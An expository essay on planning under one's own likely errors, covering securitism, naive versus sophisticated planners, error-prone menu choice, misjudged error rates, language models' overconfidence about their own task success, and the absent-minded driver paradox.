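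Securitism distinguishes between two professors whom a simpler theory treats alike. One would not write the review no matter what they resolved today. The other would write it if they sincerely decided to now, and would fail only because they would accept the invitation without intending to write.

| Theory | A professor who would fail whatever they resolved now | A professor who would write if they resolved to now |
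|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept and write |

An agent can therefore check how often its past resolutions have lasted. It should usually treat trembles as fixed, since it already intends the right act when it slips. Procrastination is less clear, because some people do keep promises to themselves. They would be wrong to give up on a good plan just because they tend to drift when they make no firm decision.

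Critics such as Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object that securitism still releases people from obligations if their bad character is firmly enough established. Jacob Ross uses the case of Sally to raise a different problem. She is a good person now, but kidnappers will corrupt her, and in five years she will kill at least one person whatever she intends today. The best she can secure now is killing exactly one person instead of two. According to Portmore's theory, Sally ought, as of today, to kill one person in five years. But when the day comes, she will be able to kill nobody, and the theory will then require that. Ross proposes instead that at every moment an agent ought to do the best it can at that moment, which never obligates Sally to kill anyone.

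Securitists can reply that people should plan around their own unsecurable failures as they would plan around someone else's. The objection is also much weaker if Sally treats the killing as a forecast rather than an instruction to her later self. She can use the forecast today to limit the harm, but when the time comes she should compare the acts open to her and kill nobody.

Timmerman and Yishai Cohen separate these two jobs in a view they call hybridism. On this view, possibilists are right about what an agent morally ought to do. But there is also a practical "ought" that takes the agent's failings into account, and in this sense it may be that the agent ought to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later. In their example, Brandi is invited to see Chad perform, but she would upset him if she went. Morally she ought to go and be supportive, but in the practical sense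 she ought to stay at home.

The dispute about obligation remains open, but an agent that wants to plan well can use the practical "ought" without settling it. Philosophers usually stipulate that the professor will certainly fail to write the review, but the practical "ought" also works when failure is uncertain. By the earlier threshold, the professor should then accept if the chance of not writing the review is below 30%.

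### Naive and sophisticated planners

A naive planner assumes that it will choose correctly at every later point. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will actually do and plans around that. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, call an agent "dynamically sophisticated" if it correctly anticipates how its actions today affect the probabilities of its later ones. In resolute choice, an agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even when it would later prefer to deviate.

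A naive professor and a possibilist professor would both accept the invitation, but for different reasons. The naive professor wrongly expects to write the review. The possibilist may know that no review will follow and still think accepting is a duty. Better evidence would change the naive professor's mind, but changing the possibilist's would take a moral argument.

The cliff walk from Sutton and Barto's textbook, where Q-learning learned the path along the edge and SARSA learned a safer one, shows how naivety can hurt a program's performance. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The program starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. A fall sends the program back to the start.

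After each step, Q-learning and SARSA both add the reward they have just received to an estimate of what will follow, but they make that estimate differently. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that SARSA bases it on the action the program selects next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action. *Temporal Difference Learning* applies this to a move towards the cliff edge. SARSA's estimate falls because the next step may lead over the cliff, while Q-learning's does not. Q-learning therefore plans naively, and SARSA plans with some sophistication.

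Each step loses 1 point, so if no steps were random, the 13-step path along the edge would score −13 and the 17-step path along the top row would score −17. But one step in ten is random and equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so the chance of a particular wrong move is 2.5% per step. The edge path has 11 squares where one wrong move means a fall: the start and the ten squares above the cliff. Each attempt therefore has about a 24% chance of ending in a fall. With restarts and the 100-point penalty for each fall included, the edge path averages roughly −50 and the top path roughly −22.

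In the textbook's comparison over 500 walks, Q-learning correctly learns the values of the best path but scores worse than SARSA while learning. The path along the edge saves 4 points compared with the top row but adds ten squares from which a single random step leads over the cliff, so it is better only if fewer than about 1.5% of steps are random. If the designers gradually reduced the random steps to none, both methods would settle on the edge path.

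### When an extra option does harm

Extra options can't hurt an agent that always picks the best one, because it can ignore the rest, but an agent that makes mistakes may pick a bad one by accident. Even a sophisticated professor might be better off without the invitation, since they could say yes by mistake before remembering what usually happens after they accept.

Suppose an agent has one option, worth 10, and then gains a second worth 8. It chooses by the logit rule from quantal response, picking each option with probability proportional to exp(u/s), where u is the option's value and a larger s means noisier choices. When s is 2, the agent picks the worse option about 27% of the time, and its expected result falls from 10 to 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 8, or about 9.46.

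Now suppose another agent chooses with the same probabilities, but its choices vary because its tastes shift from day to day. It picks the second option only on days when it actually prefers it. If the shifts average to zero for each option, the two-option menu is worth 2 × log(exp(10/2) + exp(8/2)), or about 10.63, so having the second option makes this agent better off.

| Value of the added option | Chance of picking it | Value of the menu if the cause is errors | Value of the menu if the cause is shifting tastes |
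|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10.00 | 11.39 |
| 8 | 27% | 9.46 | 10.63 |
| 6 | 12% | 9.52 | 10.25 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 9.93 | 10.01 |

With logit errors, the most harmful option to add is one slightly worse than the best, by about 2.6 points in this example. The agent rarely picks a terrible option, and it loses nothing by picking an equally good one. If the agent instead slipped 5% of the time whatever the stakes, worse options would do more harm. It would lose 0.1 on average by gaining the option worth 8, and 0.5 by gaining the option worth 0.

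The number of added options also matters. If the logit agent gains ten options worth 8 each instead of one, it chooses one of them 79% of the time, and its expected result falls to about 8.43.

Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, works out what an observer would have to see in order to describe someone as an agent of this kind. The agent first chooses among menus and then chooses from the menu it picked, and it can make mistakes both times. The options on the menus are lotteries, which lets Ke infer how much the agent values each outcome. Ke's model follows from six axioms, which in plain words are:

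- Every option has some chance of being the one the agent picks.
- If the agent picks one option over some set of rivals more often than it picks another option over the same rivals, this stays true for any other set of rivals.
- If the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery doesn't reverse the preference.
- As a lottery changes smoothly, the chance that the agent picks it changes smoothly.
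- There are always lotteries good enough, or bad enough, to push the chance of a choice above or below any given level between 0 and 1.
- The agent treats a menu as equivalent to the lottery that its own error-prone choice from the menu would produce.

The last axiom makes the agent sophisticated, so it treats the menu containing 10 and 8 as a lottery with a 73% chance of 10 and a 27% chance of 8. Ke proves that an agent satisfies all six axioms exactly when two functions describe its behaviour. The first, u, gives each option's true utility, and the second, φ, turns that utility into a tendency to choose the option. The agent picks each option with probability φ(u) divided by the sum of φ(u) over the menu, and it values a menu at the average true utility of what it would pick.

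Knowing about its mistakes doesn't stop the agent from making them. If it can choose in advance between having only the option worth 10 and having a menu with both options, it should choose to have only the one. But the difference in expected value is only 0.54, so with the same noise it makes the right choice just 57% of the time.

In the logit model, φ(u) is exp(u/s), which makes the agent equally error-prone at every level of utility. Ke's model also allows for an agent that is more careless when all its options are good. Such an agent might choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 nine times in ten, but an option worth 101 over one worth 100 only six times in ten.

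Ke tested the logit version on two classes of about 50 doctoral students in 2015 and 2016. The students first chose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. They then chose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In both questions, the options differ only in the same 11% of cases, so the logit model predicts the same split of answers. About 45 students took the chance of $5 million in the first question, but only about 35 did in the second. This is evidence against constant error-proneness, but it fits Ke's more general model because most students preferred the $5 million lottery both times. It is only weak evidence about mistakes, because the questions are a version of the Allais paradox, and economists often explain the pattern by a preference for certainty.

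Improving every option on a menu can make the menu worse for an agent that makes mistakes. For example, a logit agent with a scale of 1 almost never picks an extremely bad option over one worth 2, so a menu of those two options is worth very nearly 2. If the options improve to 2.1 and 1, the menu is worth only about 1.825, because the agent now picks the worse one about a quarter of the time.

Ke shows that this is hard to avoid in any model of mistakes. Three assumptions look reasonable but can't all be true: a menu becomes more valuable when one of its options improves and none gets worse; a menu's value lies between the values of its best and worst options; and an option stops mattering as it becomes arbitrarily bad. If a menu has two options of equal value, the second assumption implies that the menu has that value too. As one option gets steadily worse, the first assumption implies that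 the menu's value keeps falling, but the third implies that it ends up back where it began.

Giving an error-prone agent better alternatives therefore may not help it. If the agent makes serious errors less often than minor ones, it may do better choosing between a good option and an obviously terrible one than between two that are hard to tell apart.

### Disliking choice

Fudenberg and Strzalecki start from the standard logit model of choices over time, which economists use to study decisions such as when to replace a durable product. In that model the agent always likes extra options, because each gives its tastes another chance to throw up something good. The authors add a parameter κ for how much the agent dislikes choice. With a scale of s, a menu of n options is worth

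s × log(sum of exp(u/s)) − κ × s × log(n).

Setting κ to 0 gives the standard model, in which adding an option worth 8 to one worth 10 raises the menu's value from 10 to 10.63. At κ = 1, the menu with both options is worth 9.24, so the agent prefers the option worth 10 alone. The agent is indifferent between the two menus when κ is about 0.45. An agent with κ = 1 wants another option only if it would pick that option more often than it would by choosing at random. Fudenberg and Strzalecki call this agent error-averse.

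The 9.24 is lower than the 9.46 in Ke's model, although both agents pick the worse option 27% of the time. One interpretation of κ = 1 is that paying attention takes effort. The agent gets 9.46 on average from its choices, minus 0.22 for the effort of choosing better than at random. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with shifting tastes and a dislike of long menus would behave identically. So a κ of 1 shows that an agent avoids poor options, but not that it expects to pick them by mistake.

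Several of their axioms resemble Ke's, including the requirements that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. Others connect choices at different times. The agent ranks tomorrow's menus the same way whatever it gets today, and ranks today's outcomes the same way whatever menu it faces tomorrow. If two menus have the same number of options, the agent tends to choose the one containing the options it would pick more often later. Duplicating every option on two menus doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Further axioms ensure that the agent's attitudes stay the same over time and that it prefers good outcomes sooner. The remaining axiom is technical and guarantees a wide enough variety of outcomes.

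The parameter κ also affects when the agent wants to choose. Suppose the agent will receive an item on a fixed date and can choose the item either now or on that date. An agent with κ = 0 would rather choose now, because it enjoys choosing and is impatient. An agent with κ > 1 would rather wait. So would an agent with κ = 1, unless it would pick every option equally often, in which case it is indifferent.

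An agent can avoid repeated choices by committing once, as a reader does by subscribing to a magazine instead of deciding separately about each issue. Leaving price aside, if the reader would skip a fraction π of the issues, subscribing is better when κ is greater than −log(1 − π)/log 2. This threshold is about 0.42 for a reader who would skip a quarter of the issues and 1 for a reader who would skip half.

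### Telling errors from shifting tastes

We can't tell why an agent sometimes takes 8 over 10 just by watching its choices. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) models an agent whose tastes shift and who always takes the option it likes best at the time. Frick and colleagues describe such an agent's choices as random to an outside observer but deterministic from the agent's own point of view. An agent that sometimes chooses by mistake could produce the same frequencies.

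Choices between menus are more informative. An experimenter can offer the agent either the option worth 10 alone or the menu containing both options. An agent that correctly expects to make mistakes should prefer the option alone, and one that expects its tastes to shift should prefer the menu. But if the choice between menus is as noisy as the later choice from the menu, the agent that makes mistakes takes the single option 57% of the time, and the agent with shifting tastes takes it 42% of the time. The experimenter would then need roughly a hundred such choices to tell the two agents apart with reasonable confidence, or fewer if the menus differed more.

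Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest a test with two options that the agent picks equally often. An agent with κ = 0 would rather have both available than just one, while an agent with κ = 1 is indifferent. Another possible test is whether the agent prefers to choose early or late, but people may also put off a decision to get more information, or make it early to get it over with. In 2015 Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how many people prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later choices.

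Past choices can also help distinguish shifting tastes from errors. If tastes persist, someone's earlier choices help predict their later ones. Frick and colleagues give the example of a voter who keeps supporting the same party. Their model places testable restrictions on how choices in different periods can relate, and data that violated those restrictions would count against shifting tastes. But a link between past and present choices doesn't rule out errors, since errors with a common cause also persist.

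A simpler check is to offer the agent a free swap just after it has chosen. An agent that took the 8 by accident would usually swap it for the 10, while an agent that wanted the 8 would keep it. An agent with a false belief about the options would probably keep the 8 too, so the experimenter should first make sure the agent knows what each option is worth.

An agent may prefer a smaller menu because it expects to slip, because it dislikes the effort of choosing, or because, like Ulysses, it expects to want something later that it doesn't want to want. These reasons call for different remedies. A confirmation step would help with slips, but it would make choosing more tiresome for an agent that dislikes the effort, and it wouldn't stop an agent like Ulysses.

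A preference for the larger menu doesn't show that an agent is free of errors either, because a naive agent, which doesn't expect its own errors, would also choose it. Ke's last axiom requires the agent to know how often it will pick each option. Suppose an agent choosing between options worth 10 and 8 picks the worse one 27% of the time but believes it does so only 5% of the time. It thinks the menu is worth 9.9, when it is worth about 9.46. The agent would refuse to give up 0.3 to have the worse option removed, although giving it up would leave the agent about 0.24 better off.

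## Misjudging your own error rate

An agent can plan around its later errors only if it has some idea of how often it makes them. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking 70 and continuing, which yields 100 if it makes no error and 0 if it does. If it errs 40% of the time but believes it errs 20% of the time, it expects 80 from continuing. It therefore continues and averages 60, which is 10 less than it could have taken. If it errs 20% of the time but believes it errs 40% of the time, it takes the 70 when continuing would have averaged 80, so it also loses 10.

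Many misjudgments cause no loss because they don't change the agent's decision. An agent that errs 5% of the time but believes it errs 25% of the time still correctly continues. A misjudgment causes a loss only if the estimate and the true rate are on opposite sides of the 30% threshold. The loss is then 100 times the difference between the true rate and 0.3, so it can reach 70 for an underestimate, if the agent always errs, and 30 for an overestimate, if it never errs.

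If the choice comes up repeatedly, an agent that continues too often will see its own errors, but one that stops never reaches the second choice, so it gets no evidence that it would have chosen well.

### People who expect too many mistakes

Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, tested whether people can predict their own later choices when nobody else is involved. Each subject had a dollar and could withdraw any part of it immediately for a known return, leaving the rest invested. The subject then learned whether the investment's return was high or low, and could either accept that return or take an outside option with a return between the two.

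In one problem, money withdrawn at once paid 1.5 times its value. Invested money had an even chance of returning 2.2 or 0 times its value, and the subject could then take either that return or an outside option of 1. A subject who always takes the larger amount has an even chance of 2.2 or 1, which averages 1.6. If the subject takes the wrong option with probability e, the average falls to 1.6 − 1.1e. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, a subject who expects to err more than about 9% of the time should withdraw everything.

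The researchers recruited 249 people in the United States to do 20 problems of this kind, in five sets of four. Within a set, only the irrelevant low return changed. The subjects also chose how much to invest in five lotteries that paid what someone who made no mistakes would get, so that the analysis could account for attitudes to risk. Another 251 people did a version with three periods. The researchers excluded subjects who took the smaller of two sums at the last choice more than twice, which left 214 people in the first group and 226 in the second.

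In the two-period problems, about 60% of subjects invested less when the low return was below the outside option, even though they hardly ever accepted that return. The figure was close to 90% among the 44% who passed a basic check by investing everything in a lottery where they could not lose by investing. Even after choosing correctly in ten or more problems, subjects were still put off by a return they never accepted.

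Chakraborty and Kendall compared six models of what subjects expected of their own later choices. The best was the "noisy self" model, in which people expect to make more mistakes when the payoffs of their later actions are close together. It uses the same formula as quantal response but doesn't require people's expectations to match their behavior. The table shows how often the noisy self model fitted a two-period subject significantly better than each rival, and how often the rival fitted better.

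| Rival model | What the subject expects to do later | Noisy self fits better | Rival fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Always choose correctly | 55% | not tested |
| Naive | Never use the outside option | 22% | 23% |
| Cursed | Choose correctly on average, but without regard to which return came up | 46% | 2% |
| Tremble | Err at a constant rate | 38% | 2% |
| Generalized mean | Get a blend of the two payoffs | 37% | 5% |

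According to the noisy self model, subjects expected to choose correctly about 75% of the time with two periods and 70% with three. These figures somewhat overstate their pessimism, because in some problems the low return equalled the outside option, and the model counts such a tie as a 50% chance of being right.

The researchers inferred these expectations from investments instead of asking subjects about them. Subjects may just have found the later choice hard to think through and let an unpleasant number put them off, without believing that they would take the 0. The models fitted better when they also allowed subjects to give later payoffs less weight, which somewhat supports this reading. Either way, subjects planned as if their error rate were much higher than it was.

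### A flattering view of one's motives

Economists who study self-control usually worry about the opposite mistake, in which an agent underestimates its own bias. In their standard model, a present-biased agent multiplies the value of everything that happens later by a number β below 1. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin introduced partial naivete, in which the agent knows it is present-biased but overestimates its β.

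Suppose writing a book review takes effort worth 6 today and brings a benefit worth 10 later. An agent with a β of 0.5 counts the benefit as 5 and doesn't write. If it believes its β is 0.8, it expects to count the benefit as 8 and write. It therefore predicts an error rate of 0 when the true rate is 1. If it believed its β was 0.55, it would still be too optimistic, but it would correctly predict that it won't write.

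*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) shows how experience can worsen an agent's errors instead of correcting them. The agent remembers what it did but not why, and it never doubts its flattering view of its own motives. When it behaves worse than it predicted, it therefore looks for another explanation. A student who goes to more parties than planned concludes that parties must be great fun, and a smoker decides that smoking helps them concentrate. These beliefs then lead to more parties and more smoking.

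In their main example, the agent weighs enjoyment now against harm later. To judge how enjoyable something will be, it gives weight l to its long-run estimate and 1 − l to what it can tell about today's occasion. In the long run, it acts as if its β were

β − (believed β − β) × l/(1 − l).

If β is 0.6, the agent believes it is 0.8, and l is one half, the agent behaves like one with a β of 0.4. If it had known that its β was 0.6, it would have behaved accordingly.

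Heidhues and colleagues prove that this kind of harm occurs whenever the lasting facts and the day's circumstances push the best action in the same direction, as they usually do when an agent decides how much to consume. They push in opposite directions when it decides when to work, because being busy today is a reason to wait, while being busy in general is a reason to work today. A naive agent that keeps putting off work will conclude that it is usually very busy, so an average day will look like a good time to work, and the two misjudgments can cancel out.

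The model makes a strong assumption that the agent never revises its view of its motives, and someone who kept a diary of their reasons might correct the mistake. If the assumption holds, a good track record can mislead. While conditions stay the same, the agent learns to predict its own behaviour well, so its estimate of e can be right even though its explanation is wrong. The estimate fails when conditions change. A smoker may correctly predict that they will smoke through a stressful period at work, then wrongly expect to quit when it ends. Such an agent will also overestimate how much a new reward or penalty would improve its behaviour, so it may choose one that is too weak.

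### Unbiased learning that leaves a bias

Even an agent that understands its own motives can come to misjudge its ability. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, considers an agent whose reward is its effort multiplied by its ability, plus some luck. The agent starts with a correct estimate of its ability, updates it by Bayes' rule, and tries harder when it thinks it is more able.

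Suppose an agent learns more about its ability from its results when it tries harder. An agent that starts with good luck overestimates its ability, tries hard, gets clear evidence and soon corrects itself. An agent that starts with bad luck underestimates its ability and makes little effort, so it gets weak evidence and corrects itself slowly. On average, such agents are therefore underconfident.

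The direction of the bias depends on how the agent thinks effort affects luck. It estimates its ability by dividing its reward by its effort. If the variance of the reward stays the same, doubling the effort cuts the variance of this estimate to a quarter. If the agent thinks that doubling its effort also quadruples the variance of the reward, the two effects cancel out. Lemoine's condition is therefore about how much the agent thinks this variance rises when it increases its effort by 1%:

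- If the variance rises by less than 2%, agents end up underconfident on average.
- If it rises by more than 2%, they end up overconfident.
- If it rises by exactly 2%, there is approximately no average bias.

Only the agent's belief about the variance matters, whether or not it is true. The average bias is also zero if the agent fixes its effort levels in advance, because its confidence then can't affect the quality of its evidence. The proofs use approximations that work when luck and the agent's initial uncertainty are not too large.

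The bias fades slowly. In Lemoine's numerical example, it peaks in the second period and is still at 40% of its peak after ten periods and 4% after a hundred.

An agent that can stop altogether may never correct an overestimate of its error rate. Suppose an agent faces the choice between 70 and continuing many times, and its true error rate e is 20%. It starts with the equivalent of four past choices, one of them wrong, so it estimates e at 25% and continues. If it errs on the first attempt, its estimate rises to two in five and it stops. If it gets the first right and the second wrong, its estimate is two in six and it also stops. So 36% of such agents stop within two attempts, and after that they lose 10 each time without finding out that they were unlucky. An agent that looked further ahead might continue a few more times to learn its error rate.

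### What language models predict about themselves

Researchers can compare thousands of a language model's predictions about its own performance with the results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) distinguished a model's estimate of the chance that it knows the answer to a question, made before it proposes one, from its estimate of the chance that a proposed answer is true. An agent needs the first estimate to decide whether to start a task, and the second to decide whether to check its work.

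In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

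More recent models have the same problem on much harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. After the researchers removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Part of this gap comes from selection, since a list of problems that look easy to the model will include many it has misjudged.

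The forecasts still contained information. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model that took the forecasts literally would have chosen badly. Suppose that for each conjecture, the model could stop and get 70 points, or try and get 100 if it settled the conjecture and 0 if it didn't. It would have tried the 26 conjectures with forecasts of 70% or more. It settled six of those, so it would have averaged 23 points on them, compared with 70 for stopping.

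*Blind Spots* (2026) found smaller gaps for three open models on tasks in a computer terminal. Before starting, the models overestimated their success rates by 13 to 38 points on one set of tasks and by 15 to 41 points on a harder set. They lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. This weak adjustment for difficulty may be why language models and Chakraborty and Kendall's subjects err in opposite directions. The subjects only had to pick the larger of two sums, while the models faced tasks they often failed.

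*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence was usually modestly more accurate after they answered a question than before, with the largest gains in mathematics. This advantage is doubtful on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models try to fix 100 software problems. Other copies of the same models estimated the chance of success, either from the problem alone or after seeing the finished fix. The last two columns give the chance that a success received a higher estimate than a failure.

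| Model | Actual success | Average confidence in the finished fix | Ranking before the task | Ranking after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant, but seeing the finished fix didn't help the model much. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from how hard the problem was. When they told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, its overconfidence fell by up to 15 points.

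In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and predicted the run's score on hidden tests. The predictions were 13 to 40 points too high on average, and Gemini 4 Argon overestimated by the most.

Models may also favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how likely each of four competing answers was to be right. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they came to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as a user's. This preference can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini was more confident in GPT's fixes than in its own.

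### Whether choices follow predictions

An accurate estimate of e helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. It could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw the result of each contract they accepted before the next offer.

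By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most of them and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet barely improved at telling apart the tasks it could and couldn't solve. Its profits rose mainly because it became more selective, which raises profits for any agent whose estimates contain some information.

All the models made nearly rational choices given their own estimates, accepting when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declining below it. However, each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the estimate to fit the decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this, since it found that stated confidence depended more on whether a model chose to answer than on whether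 it was right.

Models do much worse when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a point for each right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for each wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed.

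These results are compatible, because Barkan and colleagues never varied the stakes. A model can follow a threshold and still fail to move it when the consequences of a mistake get worse. In the choice between 70 and continuing, such a model would accept the same error rate whether the wrong act was worth 0 or −100, although the highest error rate it should accept falls from 30% to 15%.

More thinking may help models decide when to rely on their own predictions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied models that could either act on a prediction or pass the case to a human. Describing the downsides of each option had no effect by itself, but it improved the choices of reasoning models when they also had extended time to think.

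### Correcting the estimate

An agent whose estimates are too optimistic but still informative can use its record to correct them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled three of the eight conjectures it gave itself an 80% to 89% chance of settling, and two of the 42 it gave 50% to 59%. On similar problems, it would do better to treat an estimate of 80% as about 40%, though eight cases are too few for a precise correction.

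Kaddour and colleagues did this systematically for GPT-5.2-Codex. They rescaled its confidence in finished fixes to match the results, which cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 points to 1. But rescaling can't improve how the model ranks its fixes. Since the model could barely tell its good fixes from its bad ones, the corrected estimate must be close to 35% for nearly every task. An agent with such an estimate knows to take the 70, but it can't tell when continuing would be better.

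Training can improve the ranking too. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after the models were trained on their own results. Some of the increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity. It is also unclear how far such training carries over to new kinds of task, where the Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that models trained to predict what they knew were poorly calibrated.

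An agent doesn't need to predict its failures well if they do little harm and are easy to detect. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that models struggled to judge in advance how much effort a task needed. Starting with low effort and increasing it only after a failure worked better. On one set of terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its costs by 17.4%. The method doesn't help with a choice the agent can make only once.

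## Agents that forget what they have done

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it remembers them. The earlier agent that might be impaired throughout a task should take 70 after a single error, because continuing towards 100 or 0 is then worth only 63.5 on average. If it forgot the error, it would continue instead of taking the 70.

Forgetting also limits what an agent can plan. An agent that can't tell two situations apart has to follow the same rule in both, so a fault in that rule does damage in both.

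### Forgetting a choice and forgetting that there was one

An agent has perfect recall if, at every choice, it remembers which choices it has already faced, what it knew and what it did. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. Someone who puts their keys in one of two drawers and later can't remember which drawer has imperfect recall, but they know they have already made the choice. Someone who can't remember whether they have taken today's pill has a worse problem, because they don't know whether they have already faced this choice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) named this second condition absentmindedness in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In a decision tree, it means a single path passes through the same information set more than once.

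A bad memory is only one possible reason for an agent not to know what it has done. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who can picture every junction on a highway perfectly but can't work out that this one is the 17th. They also mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the "agent" is an organisation whose staff share the same aims and instructions but can't tell each other what they have done.

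*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses decision rules to distinguish forgetting past choices from absent-mindedness. An agent that forgets what it did can still have a separate rule for each choice, whereas an absent-minded agent has one rule for all the choices it confuses and draws an action from that rule afresh each time. A fault in the rule therefore affects every draw, but a slip in carrying out one draw need not affect the next.

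### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, a driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who takes neither exit reaches a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the two exits apart and won't remember passing the first.

A driver who has to settle on one action won't get home. One who plans to exit will do so at the first junction and get 0, and one who plans to continue will end up at the motel and get 1.

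The driver can do better by leaving the decision to chance at each junction. If they continue with probability p each time, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each junction gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. With this plan the driver reaches, on average, the disastrous area on three trips in nine, home on two and the motel on four.

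Isbell proved that randomising can beat every definite plan only if the agent is absent-minded. For other agents, the value of a random choice at an information set is an average of the values of the available actions, so taking the best one is at least as good. The driver's formula contains p² because the driver applies the same rule twice on one trip.

A driver who could count junctions would get 4, so a reliable way of keeping count would raise the expected payoff by about 2.67. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids to study the forgetting itself, but a real agent should look for one before randomising.

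### Reconsidering at the junction

The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan as soon as they reach a junction. Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. On reaching a junction, they think there is an even chance that it is the second one, so exiting looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. But the driver has learned nothing, because they knew in the bar that they would reach a junction. The reasoning also undermines itself, because a driver who reasons this way would have left at the first junction, so this must be the first one, where exiting is worth 0.

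Randomising doesn't remove the puzzle. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three. On reaching a junction, they should therefore believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. Suppose they now consider a new value of p for this junction and any later one. If α is the probability that this is the first junction, the new value is worth

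α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α at 3/5, the driver calculates that the best p is 1/3, with an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping p at 2/3. But drivers who always continue with probability 1/3 average only 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the original plan. A driver who reasons this way would keep the original p only if it were 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

The calculation goes wrong because it counts some effects twice. When the driver imagines being at the first junction, the formula already includes the effect of the new p at the second. It then counts that effect again for the possibility that the driver is already at the second junction.

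In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) hold that there is no inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only the action there, and should treat the action at the other as fixed by the plan. Exiting is then worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an average of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first junction, since the driver follows the plan at the second, and 1 at the second junction, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry also note in *The Forgetful Passenger* that a plan that is best at the start passes this test later.

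The driver can also avoid the double counting by weighing whole trips instead of visits to junctions. They can then assume that a new p would apply at both junctions. Every trip includes at least one junction, so the driver learns nothing about which trip this is by reaching one. The value of a new p is again 4p − 3p², so 2/3 is still best.

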